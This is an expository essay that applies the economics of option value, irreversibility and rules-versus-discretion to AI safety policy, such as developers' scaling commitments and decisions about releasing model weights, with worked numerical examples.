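# The option value of flexibility and the value of commitment in AI safety policy

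## Commitment, discretion and learning: the problem and its terms

An AI developer or a government can bind itself to a safety rule now, or keep the right to decide later, when it knows more. Economists have studied what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open while evidence comes in, and what it gains by giving up a choice it expects to get wrong later.

A developer may have to decide today whether to promise that it will halt training if its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, made a similar promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing training before a model's capabilities outran the measures in place to contain it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressed to the British government's work on the subject, the company described its pledge to pause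 or delay as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic (2026) has since replaced the policy with one that leaves it more discretion.

Over the coming year, the developer can expect to understand the danger better, because it will have run more tests and watched more people use its models. It can also expect more commercial pressure, with more customers waiting for the next model and rivals close behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called a commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks competition over good safety practice can counteract it.

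Expecting to learn more is a reason to keep discretion, while expecting more pressure is a reason to commit. If only the developer's knowledge were going to change, a promise could do no good. Next year's managers would have the same aims as today's and more information, so they could do whatever the promise would have required, or something better. If only the pressure were going to change, the developer should bind itself now, while its judgement is at its best. In practice both change together, often for the same reason. A much more capable model reveals more about the danger and is also worth more money to release, so the people who hold the new evidence also have the most to gain from reading it favourably.

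*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 revision, argues that a commitment makes it harder for a company to do wrong later if the company foresaw the future well enough to choose the right one, but harder to do right if it foresaw the future badly. The writer came to think that good binding commitments are harder to design than they had seemed. The writer is defending a change, but the view comes from experience of running such a policy.

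A company that has kept its freedom to decide does not always give in to pressure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports one such case. According to the passage from Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Six weeks is a significant delay when, by the same account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, it is weak evidence of how any company would treat a year-long halt.

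### The terms

An *irreversible decision* is one that cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost or delay that is large relative to what is at stake. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies, but one that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a hosted model that thousands of businesses have built into their products falls between those cases. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when the available repair is not enough. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) offers a practical two-part test: how far an action's effects would fade if one stopped sustaining them, and how far one could reverse them by trying.

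*Learning* is the arrival of evidence that could change which action is best, not merely the passage of time. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology is learning if one result would lead the developer to release the model and another would lead it to hold back. Anthropic supported an extensive trial on biological risk and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some evidence arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is *learning by waiting*. Other evidence arrives only as developers scale up the technology or people use it, which is *learning by doing*.

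*Commitment* means removing some of one's own later choices or attaching a costly penalty to them. A developer commits itself if it signs a contract that requires it to pay a ruinous sum if it trains past a stated level of capability without stated safeguards. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, compares a commitment to a binding contract that specifies future actions, which may depend on circumstances. A commitment can therefore allow for new evidence, provided its maker can say beforehand what evidence will matter.

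*Discretion* is the right to choose later, based on what is known then. For example, Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes in his essay that if Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, "we would stop". This is a forecast of how the company would use its discretion, and it leaves every later choice available. Barro treats discretion as a contract with no restrictions, in which a person promises only to do whatever best serves his aims when the time comes, and he notes that such a promise is easy to enforce.

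*Credibility* is the degree to which other people expect a commitment to hold. Even a commitment written into law can deserve little belief. Americans who held gold, or contracts denominated in gold, had the Gold Standard Act behind them, but in Barro's account the events of 1933 showed that the law did not protect them adequately. An informal commitment can still deserve considerable belief, as when a government keeps paying its debts because a default would deter future lenders.

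*Bias* is the gap between what the later decision-maker will want and what is best by the standard used when the rule is made. Managers of a company whose revenue depends on a launch may, even in good faith, accept a level of risk they would have refused a year earlier. A rule does not necessarily remove this bias, which can instead affect judgments about whether the rule applies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's own risk assessments under the old policy, when the next level of safeguards looked very hard to reach.

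A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is best today but its maker will not want to carry it out later. The standard example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). A government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, and nobody would if people believed that it would never put up dams and levees there. But once the houses stand, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the levees.

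The government in this story is neither short-sighted nor selfish, and its aims never change. It still has a problem because other people act on what they expect it to do. A developer could face the same problem. Suppose its promise to halt persuades a legislature to leave safety to the industry. Once the legislature has moved on to other business, the company already has the benefit of its promise, and keeping it would mostly hurt the company. Commercial pressure can bias managers by changing what they want, but time inconsistency can bias even managers whose aims stay the same.

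### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which levels of AI capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight for halting its development. All twelve provide for their own revision, so the developer keeps some discretion however firm the wording. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, which makes a breach unlawful but leaves much of the content to the developer.

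Many frameworks rest on *if-then commitments*, which are promises that if a model has a given capability, the developer will have given safeguards in place or will delay until it does. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the developer first names a "tripwire" capability, such as the ability to give a malicious person advice that creates a substantial chance of their producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Until the developer can meet those conditions, it should not deploy or even store the model. Because tests may miss what a model can do, the developer can leave a buffer by acting when the model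 seems close to the tripwire.

This kind of commitment fixes the response but lets the evidence determine when it applies. A developer who thinks the dangerous capability is decades away can sign because it expects little burden, while one who expects the capability next year can sign as an urgent precaution. Such commitments vary greatly in how much they fix. In the versions that the Carnegie Endowment compared in 2024, OpenAI allowed deployment only of models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place, while Google DeepMind kept the discretion to decide case by case which safeguards a given level of capability required.

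In 2023 Anthropic took a middle course between commitment and discretion. It modelled its "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, but unlike the pathogens in the upper biosafety levels, the systems in the upper AI levels did not yet exist. The company therefore defined safeguards for its current models and for the next level of risk, and promised that before it trained a model at that next level, it would define the tests for the level above it. In effect, it committed to a deadline for defining those tests but kept its discretion over what they would be.

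### What "keeping options open" can mean

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay about strategy for effective altruism (a social movement concerned with doing the most good), concludes that under high uncertainty there is often reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to reverse. In AI policy, people use "keeping options open" for at least three different things, and this general argument from option value supports different advice about each.

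Preserving flexibility can mean not taking a dangerous step. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them next year. The harder the step is to undo and the more the developer expects to learn, the more strongly the argument favours delay. Sunstein describes the corresponding legal principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. But the losses from delay can outweigh its benefits. MichaelA points out that delay often reduces the benefits of a good action and can remove the chance to take it. MichaelA adds that waiting makes sense only if one will be better informed later or the action itself will become more worthwhile.

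Keeping options open can mean not adopting a rule. A legislature that passes no law on AI keeps its freedom to write a better one later. This is a reason to wait to the extent that the rule would be hard to repeal or would sink money into the wrong safeguards. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that costs as well as benefits can be irreversible, as when a policy requires equipment that has only one use. But without a rule, developers remain free to take a dangerous step. A law that forbade publishing certain model weights for a year would close an option for developers and preserve one for everybody else, because the legislature could let the law lapse, but nobody could recall the weights once they were published. In such a case, wanting to keep options open is a reason to adopt the rule.

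Some arguments against binding oneself would hold even if nobody expected to learn anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, declines to commit unilaterally on the grounds that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Keeping options open can also mean keeping the power to adopt a rule later. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit, even where its policy did not require it to. It kept the power to pause without adopting a rule for using it. Option value is a reason to protect such powers and to spend money on them now, for example on staff who can test models, contracts that permit delay, and legal authority that a regulator may never need. This holds whether or not one wants a rule today. But a power can weaken without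 anyone choosing to give it up. A company that has promised customers a new model by spring is still formally free to pause, but pausing will be harder, and a government that waits for better evidence may lose the political support it needs to pass a law.

Much disagreement over flexibility comes from confusing these meanings. A developer that declines to bind itself and meanwhile trains a more dangerous model keeps its freedom to choose a rule but gives up the chance to learn more before training that model.

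### Where the two theories come from

The theory of waiting began in environmental economics in 1974, with decisions such as whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows what it would be worth if preserved. This work introduced *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to use later information, provided nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn to be present together. Investment economists developed a closely related idea, *real option value*, for factories and other projects that a firm can postpone. It is the gain from being free to postpone a decision, compared with having to decide now or never.

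The modern theory of rules and discretion comes from work on monetary and fiscal policy in the late 1970s. Economists had argued about rules for much longer, but Barro recalls that the older case for them rested on officials' ignorance or bad motives, and gave no reason to constrain an official who was clever and well-meaning. Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that discretion had seemed to dominate, since a central bank with discretion could always follow whatever policy a good rule would prescribe. Kydland and Prescott overturned this argument in 1977. They showed that a central bank which does what is best at each moment can end up with high inflation and no less unemployment, because the public anticipates the temptation to inflate and adjusts its expectations. In later work on taxation, they concluded that the best tax plan is also almost surely one the government would want to abandon.

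Each theory omits most of the other's subject. The basic theory of waiting assumes that whoever decides later will have the same aims as whoever waits, so it does not account for temptation. Kydland and Prescott remarked in a footnote that uncertainty was not the central issue of their essay.

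## How the chance to learn adds value to waiting

Suppose a developer has trained a model and is deciding whether to publish its weights, which nobody could then recall. The model will matter this year and next, before better models replace it. Each year that the weights are public brings a gain of 10 if the model is safe, or a loss of 50 if it is dangerous, meaning that criminals could use it to do serious harm. The developer thinks the model is safe with probability 0.9. These hypothetical figures include gains and losses to everybody, and a gain next year counts as much as the same gain this year.

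Having the weights public is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average in each period, so releasing them now is worth 8, compared with 0 for never releasing them. Release therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, which requires expected benefits to exceed expected costs.

But the developer can wait a year. If it learns nothing in that time, it will release the weights next year and gain 4 from a single period. If it learns during the year whether the model is safe, it will release only a safe one, so it has a 0.9 chance of gaining 10, which is worth 9. Waiting to learn whether the model is safe is therefore better than releasing now, even though release has a positive expected value and waiting gives up a year of use.

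| Plan | Result if safe (0.9) | Result if dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out this logic for land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In the same year, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a model of a planner deciding how much of a natural area to develop. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate that model in simpler notation. The planner chooses how much to develop in each of two periods, and developed land stays developed. The planner knows what development is worth in the first period but not in the second, perhaps because a wild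 plant on the land may turn out to be useful. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of it or none.

Fisher and Hanemann compare a planner who will learn nothing before the second period with one who will know the truth by then. The first must choose the option that is best on average. For the developer, that is releasing next year, which is worth 4, rather than never releasing, which is worth 0. The second planner can do what is best in each case, so the developer would gain 10 if the model is safe and avoid the loss if it is dangerous, which is worth 9 on average.

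The difference, 9 − 4 = 5, is the quasi-option value. If X is next period's payoff from release and E stands for an expected value, the formula is

quasi-option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

The value of learning the truth cannot be negative, because someone who knows the truth can always do what they would have done without knowing it. The developer's payoff this year is also uncertain, but that doesn't change the calculation, because no evidence will arrive in time to affect it.

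One can also think of the 5 as a tax on releasing now. A developer that ignored the chance to learn would compare 8 for releasing now with 4 for releasing next year, and would release now. A tax of 5 would reduce the 8 to 3, and the developer would wait. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) describes the correct tax as the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would later want to reverse the step. Here, that happens only if the model proves dangerous, so the tax is 0.1 × 50 = 5.

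Waiting can be the worse choice even when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to the economist A. M. Freeman, who had disputed that the value was always positive. They argued that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. Suppose the developer thought the chance of danger was 5% instead of 10%. Releasing now would be worth 14, waiting without learning 7, and waiting to learn 9.5. Quasi-option value would be 2.5, but waiting to learn would still be worth 4.5 less than releasing now. Arrow and Fisher had written that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one must then weigh against its costs as usual.

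The 1985 paper also warns against adding quasi-option value as a separate benefit to an analysis that already allows for learning. In the example, the value of 9 for waiting already includes it, so adding another 5 for "option value" would count it twice. Quasi-option value is a correction for analyses that replace uncertain quantities with their averages and ignore that a later decision can respond to what has been learned.

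The correction can be large in absolute terms even when the odds favour development. In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann consider a perennial wild relative of corn found in a remote mountain area of Jalisco, Mexico. Using partly hypothetical numbers, they assume a 25% chance that preserving the area will bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it will, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. The option value is still $328 million, so the planner should develop now only if that brings at least that much more in the current period than preservation would.

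These results hold if the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step, and they are clearest for all-or-nothing choices such as publishing weights. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes a long dispute over how far they extend to choices of degree, such as how much of something to build, and concludes that they extend quite widely. Some evidence suggests that people reason this way without being taught the theory. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) varied how much information participants could expect before a later choice, and found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today.

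### Real option value

Investment economists measure the value of waiting differently. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can spend $800 to build a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Pindyck values the freedom to wait at the difference, $86.

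The firm's freedom to build later resembles a financial call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up this option, so Pindyck adds the option's value of $386 to the $800 cost of building. The total of $1,186 exceeds the $1,100 that the factory's output is worth, so the firm should wait. Pindyck shows that it should wait even if it could insure itself fully against changes in the price of widgets, so the result doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk.

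A developer that is free to wait can get 9, while one that has to decide now or never can get 8 by releasing. The difference, 1, is the real option value, a measure that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made standard in a 1994 book.

So the same decision has a quasi-option value of 5 and a real option value of 1. Economists argued for some years about whether the two concepts were equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if one waits, while real option value is the net value of waiting if one will learn.

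The working-paper version, *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), gives the arithmetic. Waiting to learn is worth 9 more than never releasing. Being able to release next year accounts for 4 of this, which Traeger calls the *simple option value*. The other 5 is quasi-option value. The developer should release now only if doing so is worth more than the sum of the two. Releasing now is worth 8, so the developer should wait. Real option value is that sum minus the value of releasing now, or 5 + 4 − 8 = 1.

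When the subtraction gives a negative number, as it does at a 5% chance of danger, the developer releases now and the real option value is zero. When release has a negative expected value, there is nothing to subtract. At a 20% chance of danger, for example, an uninformed developer would never release, while one that waited to learn the truth could expect 8, so quasi-option value and real option value are both 8. The two measures often differ in size, but anyone who applies Traeger's rules correctly will reach the same decision with either.

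*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) nevertheless argues that quasi-option value is of little practical use. For the version of the widget factory in Dixit and Pindyck's book, where the amounts are twice as large as those above, it finds a real option value of 173 and a quasi-option value of 227. Its main criticism is that quasi-option value can guide a decision only after one adds the simple option value, and then gives the same answer as real option value. It also objects that quasi-option value leaves out what the project would earn in the meantime. If release this year brought the developer an extra, certain gain of 2, releasing now would be worth 10 and waiting 9, so the developer should release. Real option value would correctly fall to zero, but quasi-option value would still be 5.

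This is a good reason not to base a decision on quasi-option value alone, but Traeger points out that quasi-option value helps to explain a decision, because it separates the gain from learning from the loss from delay. It also correctly measures what evidence is worth to someone who is going to wait anyway. If a law forbade the developer to publish before next year, a test that revealed the truth would raise its prospects from 4 to 9, so the test would be worth 5. A developer free to publish today would get 8 without the test and 9 with it, so the test would be worth 1. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) draws the same distinction between the value of information to someone who has kept the option open and its value in the decision as a whole.

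### Why only bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) uses the theory to explain why investment swings so sharply between booms and recessions. Under its rule, an investor should start an irreversible project now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next period will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The size of the mistake is the amount the investor would then pay to undo the investment.

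By waiting a year, the developer gives up the expected benefit of releasing during that year, which is 4. There is a 0.1 chance that the year's evidence will show release to be a mistake, in which case having waited avoids a loss of 50 in later years. The expected loss avoided is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 4, so the developer should wait.

The size of the gain from a safe model next year does not affect this comparison. Suppose the model, if safe, would bring 1,000 next year instead of 10, with everything else the same. Releasing now would be worth 899 and waiting to learn would be worth 900, so waiting would still be better by the same margin of 1. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the published version of 1983. Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* that the investor collects the profits that follow good news whether they invest early or wait,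 so those profits cancel out in the comparison.

The loss from bad news does not cancel out when the developer compares releasing now with waiting. If next year's loss from a dangerous model were 60 instead of 50, waiting would be better by 2. If it were 30, the expected loss from releasing by mistake would be only 3, and the developer should release now. Listing all the good the model might eventually do therefore won't settle the question, at least if the developer will still be able to release the model later.

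The principle applies only to future gains, with the current return held fixed. A large benefit this year is therefore a reason to release early, while the prospect of one next year is not. If a safe model brought 12 in each period instead of 10, a year's delay would lose the developer 5.8, so it should release now.

Bernanke concludes, contrary to the habits of cost-benefit analysis, that a project's expected value is a poor guide to whether to go ahead with it today. In the example with the gain of 1,000, release is worth 899, but the developer should still wait. A far less important model might gain 1 in each period if safe and lose 1 if dangerous, with the same probabilities. Its release is worth only 1.6, but the developer should go ahead at once, because waiting a year would lose 0.8 and the evidence could save only 0.1.

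Bernanke also shows that the conclusion holds for investors who enjoy risk as well as for those who dislike it. *Investment under Uncertainty* reports an experiment with students and professional traders that tested whether people who can invest later ignore the good outcome and respond to the bad one. The participants' behaviour was broadly in line with the theory.

### How fast and how good the evidence must be

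So far the developer has learned the whole truth in a year. Real tests miss things. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model with probability q and never raises a false alarm about a safe one. The developer releases any model that passes. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 50 = 4 + 5q.

This exceeds 8 only if q is greater than 0.8. A test that catches three in four dangerous models raises the value of waiting from 4 to 7.75. That is not enough to justify waiting by itself, but the test is well worth running if the developer is waiting for some other reason.

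False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the test flags a safe model with probability f, and the developer withholds every flagged model, waiting is worth 4 + 5q − 9f. Even a test that catches every dangerous model does not justify a year's delay if it flags more than one safe model in nine.

Evidence also has to be able to change the decision. Next year, releasing the weights will be better for the developer than withholding them if the chance of danger is below one in six, or about 17%. Suppose a study is equally likely to lower the developer's estimate of that chance from 10% to 5% or raise it to 15%. Both figures are below 17%, so the developer would release the weights either way, and waiting for the study is worth 4, the same as waiting without one. Graham-Tomasi makes the general point that the prospect of learning should not affect a decision if nothing one could learn would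 show that decision to be wrong.

So counting new papers or completed evaluations is a poor way to measure how fast a developer is learning. The count may rise quickly even when no plausible result would change the decision. It is more useful to ask beforehand which result would lead the developer to withhold the model, and how likely that result is if the model is dangerous.

The value of waiting also depends on how long the test takes compared with how long the model will be in use. Suppose the model will be in use for twelve months, with a gain of 10 or a loss of 50 in each month. Releasing now is worth 12 × 4 = 48. Waiting k months for a test that catches a share q of dangerous models is worth (12 − k) × (4 + 5q). Waiting for a perfect test is worth 54 if it takes six months, which is better than releasing now, but only 45 if it takes seven. A test that catches half of dangerous models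 justifies a wait of up to four months, and one that catches a fifth justifies up to two.

"Rapid learning" here means getting evidence that is good enough to change a choice while that choice is still open. A quick, mediocre test can therefore be a better reason to wait than a slow, excellent one. The long trial of biological risk that Anthropic supported was too slow to meet this definition, although its evidence could still inform decisions about later models.

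Faster testing can make developers release later. *News About News* finds that good news about a project's returns encourages investment, but news that information may arrive sooner discourages it. In the twelve-month example, a developer whose perfect test will take seven months should release now. If it learns that the test will take only one month, waiting becomes worth 99 and it should hold the model back. This kind of delay is a sign that the tests have improved, although customers might think the developer has lost confidence.

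### When one of the conditions fails

Waiting is better than releasing in the two-period example because four conditions all hold: release is irreversible, the developer is uncertain, it will learn something useful in time, and it can postpone the release.

**Irreversibility.** If the developer could withdraw the weights next year at no cost, it should release them now. It would collect 4 on average this year and then, knowing the truth, keep only a safe model in use, which is worth another 9, for a total of 13 compared with 9 from waiting. If withdrawing a dangerous model costs c, and c is less than the 50 it would save, releasing now is worth 13 − 0.1c, which is better than waiting as long as c is below 40. Waiting may therefore not be justified even when a release is quite costly to reverse. These figures already include the expected harm in the first year, which withdrawal cannot undo.

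**Uncertainty.** A developer that knows its model is safe has nothing to learn by waiting, and gets 20 by releasing now but only 10 by waiting. One that knows its model is dangerous also has nothing to learn, and should never release it. Learning adds little if the developer is nearly certain. At a 1% chance of danger, releasing now is worth 18.8 and waiting to learn is worth 9.9. With the example's payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The example's 10% is just above that, so a slightly lower estimate would reverse the decision.

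Bernanke's example of an oil cartel shows how the value of waiting can change over time. Investors in an energy-importing country can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Either kind is sure to earn something, while uninvested money earns nothing. When the cartel first forms, investors expect it to collapse, so they keep building machines that use a lot of energy. As it survives, they become less sure and may stop investing altogether, because either kind of machine could turn out to be the wrong one. Eventually they conclude that the cartel will last, and they spend the money they have accumulated on energy-saving machines. Investment pauses when investors are most uncertain, and it resumes without any dramatic news because each further period the cartel survives is evidence that it will last.

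If the year will bring no useful evidence, waiting is worth 4 and the developer should release now, which is worth 8. Bernanke states that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the investment decision. On this theory, the deep uncertainty about AI that people often cite as a reason to wait is a reason only if waiting will reduce it. A developer may still have good grounds to withhold a model whose dangers nobody will understand better next year, but those grounds would have to come from the size or likelihood of the harm, and they would support withholding the model next year too.

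**Freedom to postpone.** If the developer must release now or never, it compares 8 with 0 and releases. The ordinary cost-benefit rule is correct in such cases. Pindyck's examples are a lease about to expire and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. More often, waiting creates only a risk of losing the opportunity. If the developer has a probability r of losing the chance to release while it waits, and gets nothing if that happens, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − r). This is less than 8 when r exceeds one in nine.

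A rival can also weaken the developer's reason for waiting, even if the developer is still free to wait. If another company is about to publish an equally capable and dangerous model, withholding this one will not prevent most of the harm, so the developer can no longer save the 50 it hoped to save by learning more.

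## When learning argues for caution and when it argues for going ahead

In the weight-release example, the developer loses only a year of use by waiting. Many precautions also require spending money that can't be recovered. Suppose the developer must build a secure data centre to guard the weights while it waits, and the centre would have no other use. Before that expense, waiting to learn is worth 9 and releasing now is worth 8, so if the centre costs more than 1, releasing now is better.

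Now suppose the developer could sell the centre for its full price as soon as the model proved safe. It would lose the money only if the model proved dangerous and the weights needed guarding permanently, which has a probability of 0.1. If the centre costs c, waiting would be worth 9 − 0.1c, so the developer should wait if the centre costs less than 10. That limit is ten times what it would be if the developer couldn't resell the centre.

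### Two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy

Climate economists have studied this problem in the most detail. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which favours cutting emissions early. But a country that replaces its power stations cannot recover the money if warming turns out to do little harm, which favours waiting. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses the tension between these two effects.

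Earlier work had concentrated on irreversible damage. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) considered a polluted lake where a less desirable species replaces the trout. The trout may then never return, even if the water becomes almost as clean as before. They argued that a government that controls pollution now can always allow it again later, while one that fails to control it may lose the trout for good. The government can indeed allow the pollution again, but it cannot recover what it spent on a treatment plant.

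A made-up case shows how, with such spending, learning can be a reason for less precaution today. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that next year's AI models will be able to run cyberattacks costing 100. Equipment that would prevent the damage costs 8 if ordered now or 9 if ordered next year. If the government will learn nothing in the meantime, ordering now is worth 0.1 × 100 − 8 = 2 and ordering next year is worth 1, so it should order now. If it will know by next year whether the attacks are coming, it can wait and buy the equipment only if they are, which is worth 0.1 × (100 − 9) = 9.1.

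If the government could resell unneeded equipment for what it paid, ordering now would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than waiting. So the reason to wait is that the government can't recover the money. The case for waiting also depends on the equipment arriving in time. If equipment ordered next year would prevent less than 29% of the damage, the government should order now even though it will know more later.

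In the climate models of the 1990s, the case for waiting to cut emissions was usually stronger than the case for acting early, but neither effect was large. Kolstad's simulations in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) showed a small effect from sunk spending on emissions control and no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases. The working-paper version of Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) adapted an existing empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less today.

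Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, gives two reasons why lasting emissions mattered so little in these models. First, irreversibility meant only that emissions could not fall below zero. That limit matters if bad news would make a government want to take back its earlier emissions, and the damages in the models were not severe enough for that. Second, the gases already in the atmosphere decay so slowly that one period's emissions make little difference to the total.

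Neither reason applies to the developer with the weights. It would want to take them back if it got bad news, and a single release causes all the harm in the example.

Webster also proves that, in a two-period choice, future learning has no effect on today's decision unless today's action changes the marginal cost of later actions (the cost of doing slightly more or less of them). Suppose a city decides this year how much to spend on computer security in its hospitals, and next year how much to spend on it in its schools. If neither choice affects the costs or benefits of the other, learning about schools next year is no reason to change the hospital budget now. In simulations with a detailed model of the climate and the economy, Webster found that the best restriction on emissions today was the same whether or not the uncertainty would later be resolved, because the model contained few links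 between periods. Webster adds that most climate models leave out links that could be important.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) ranked the two irreversibilities in the opposite order, finding that the build-up of greenhouse gases affected the best rate of emissions more than sunk investment did. Its model treated the gases as irreversible if they do not decay, and let the accumulated stock raise the probability of a catastrophe. Decision-makers in the model cannot act on new information, so the result concerns irreversibility without learning. It still shows that the findings of Kolstad and of Ulph and Ulph depended on treating climate damage as moderate and on defining irreversibility narrowly. An AI policy aimed at catastrophe is closer to Narain and Fisher's case, while one aimed at ordinary chatbot errors is closer to those of Kolstad and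 of Ulph and Ulph.

A precaution that is easy to reverse can reduce the conflict between acting early and staying flexible. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave more flexibility. The same reasoning would favour renting secure computing capacity for a year over building it.

### Why better information can push either way

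The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information can make the best choice today either more or less cautious. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate his test, which depends on how the benefit of going a little further today varies with what the decision-maker will believe tomorrow. Better information spreads those beliefs out, because some results will be alarming and others reassuring. If the graph of the benefit against those beliefs is concave (it bends downwards), this spread lowers the average benefit and the decision-maker should do less today. If it is convex (it bends upwards), the decision-maker should do more.

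Let p be the developer's estimate next year of the chance that the model is dangerous. If the weights are already public, next year is worth 10 − 60p. If they are not, the developer can choose the better of 10 − 60p and 0. Early release therefore lowers next year's payoff only when p is above one in six. With no new evidence, p stays at 0.1 and early release does not change next year's payoff. With full evidence, p becomes 0 or 1, and early release lowers next year's payoff by 5 on average, which is the quasi-option value.

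The graph for the government buying cyber defences has the same shape, but here the irreversible step is the precaution. If p stays at 0.1, ordering early saves the government 9 next year, when it would otherwise have to buy the equipment. With full evidence, ordering early saves 9 only if the attacks are coming, or 0.9 on average, which is less than the 8 it must spend now. In both cases, learning counts against the irreversible step.

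This pattern is less reliable when the choice is a matter of degree. Ulph and Ulph proved that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of the conditions under which Epstein's result gives a definite direction. Gollier and colleagues found a condition that gives a definite direction for a substance that may be toxic, where the harm depends on how much people have consumed in total. Better information justifies consuming less today only if "prudence" is more than twice "absolute risk aversion". Prudence measures how much extra a person saves when future income becomes riskier, and absolute risk aversion measures how much they dislike a risk of a given size.

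The condition is hard to meet. Under the standard assumption of constant relative risk aversion, it holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1, so a very risk-averse society would consume more of the suspect substance when it expects to learn more. Such a society can cut back later if the news is bad, so it has less need to sacrifice today. But planning to adjust later also exposes it to more variation in how much risk it will bear, and a prudent society prepares for that by holding back now.

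The kind of uncertainty matters too. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) studies a planner deciding when to make a single, costly and permanent cut in pollution. The planner acts later on average when the cost of pollution has larger random fluctuations. The planner also does not know whether that cost is trending up or down, and acts earlier on average when the possible trends are steeper.

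*Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* (Lange and Treich, 2008) concludes that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for emitting more or less today. The answer depends on the particular costs and benefits over time. The same applies to AI, including the argument that governments should delay AI laws because they will soon know more.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

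In the calculations so far, the developer learns by waiting. If it could find out whether the weights were dangerous only by publishing them, it would learn nothing from waiting a year and should release them now.

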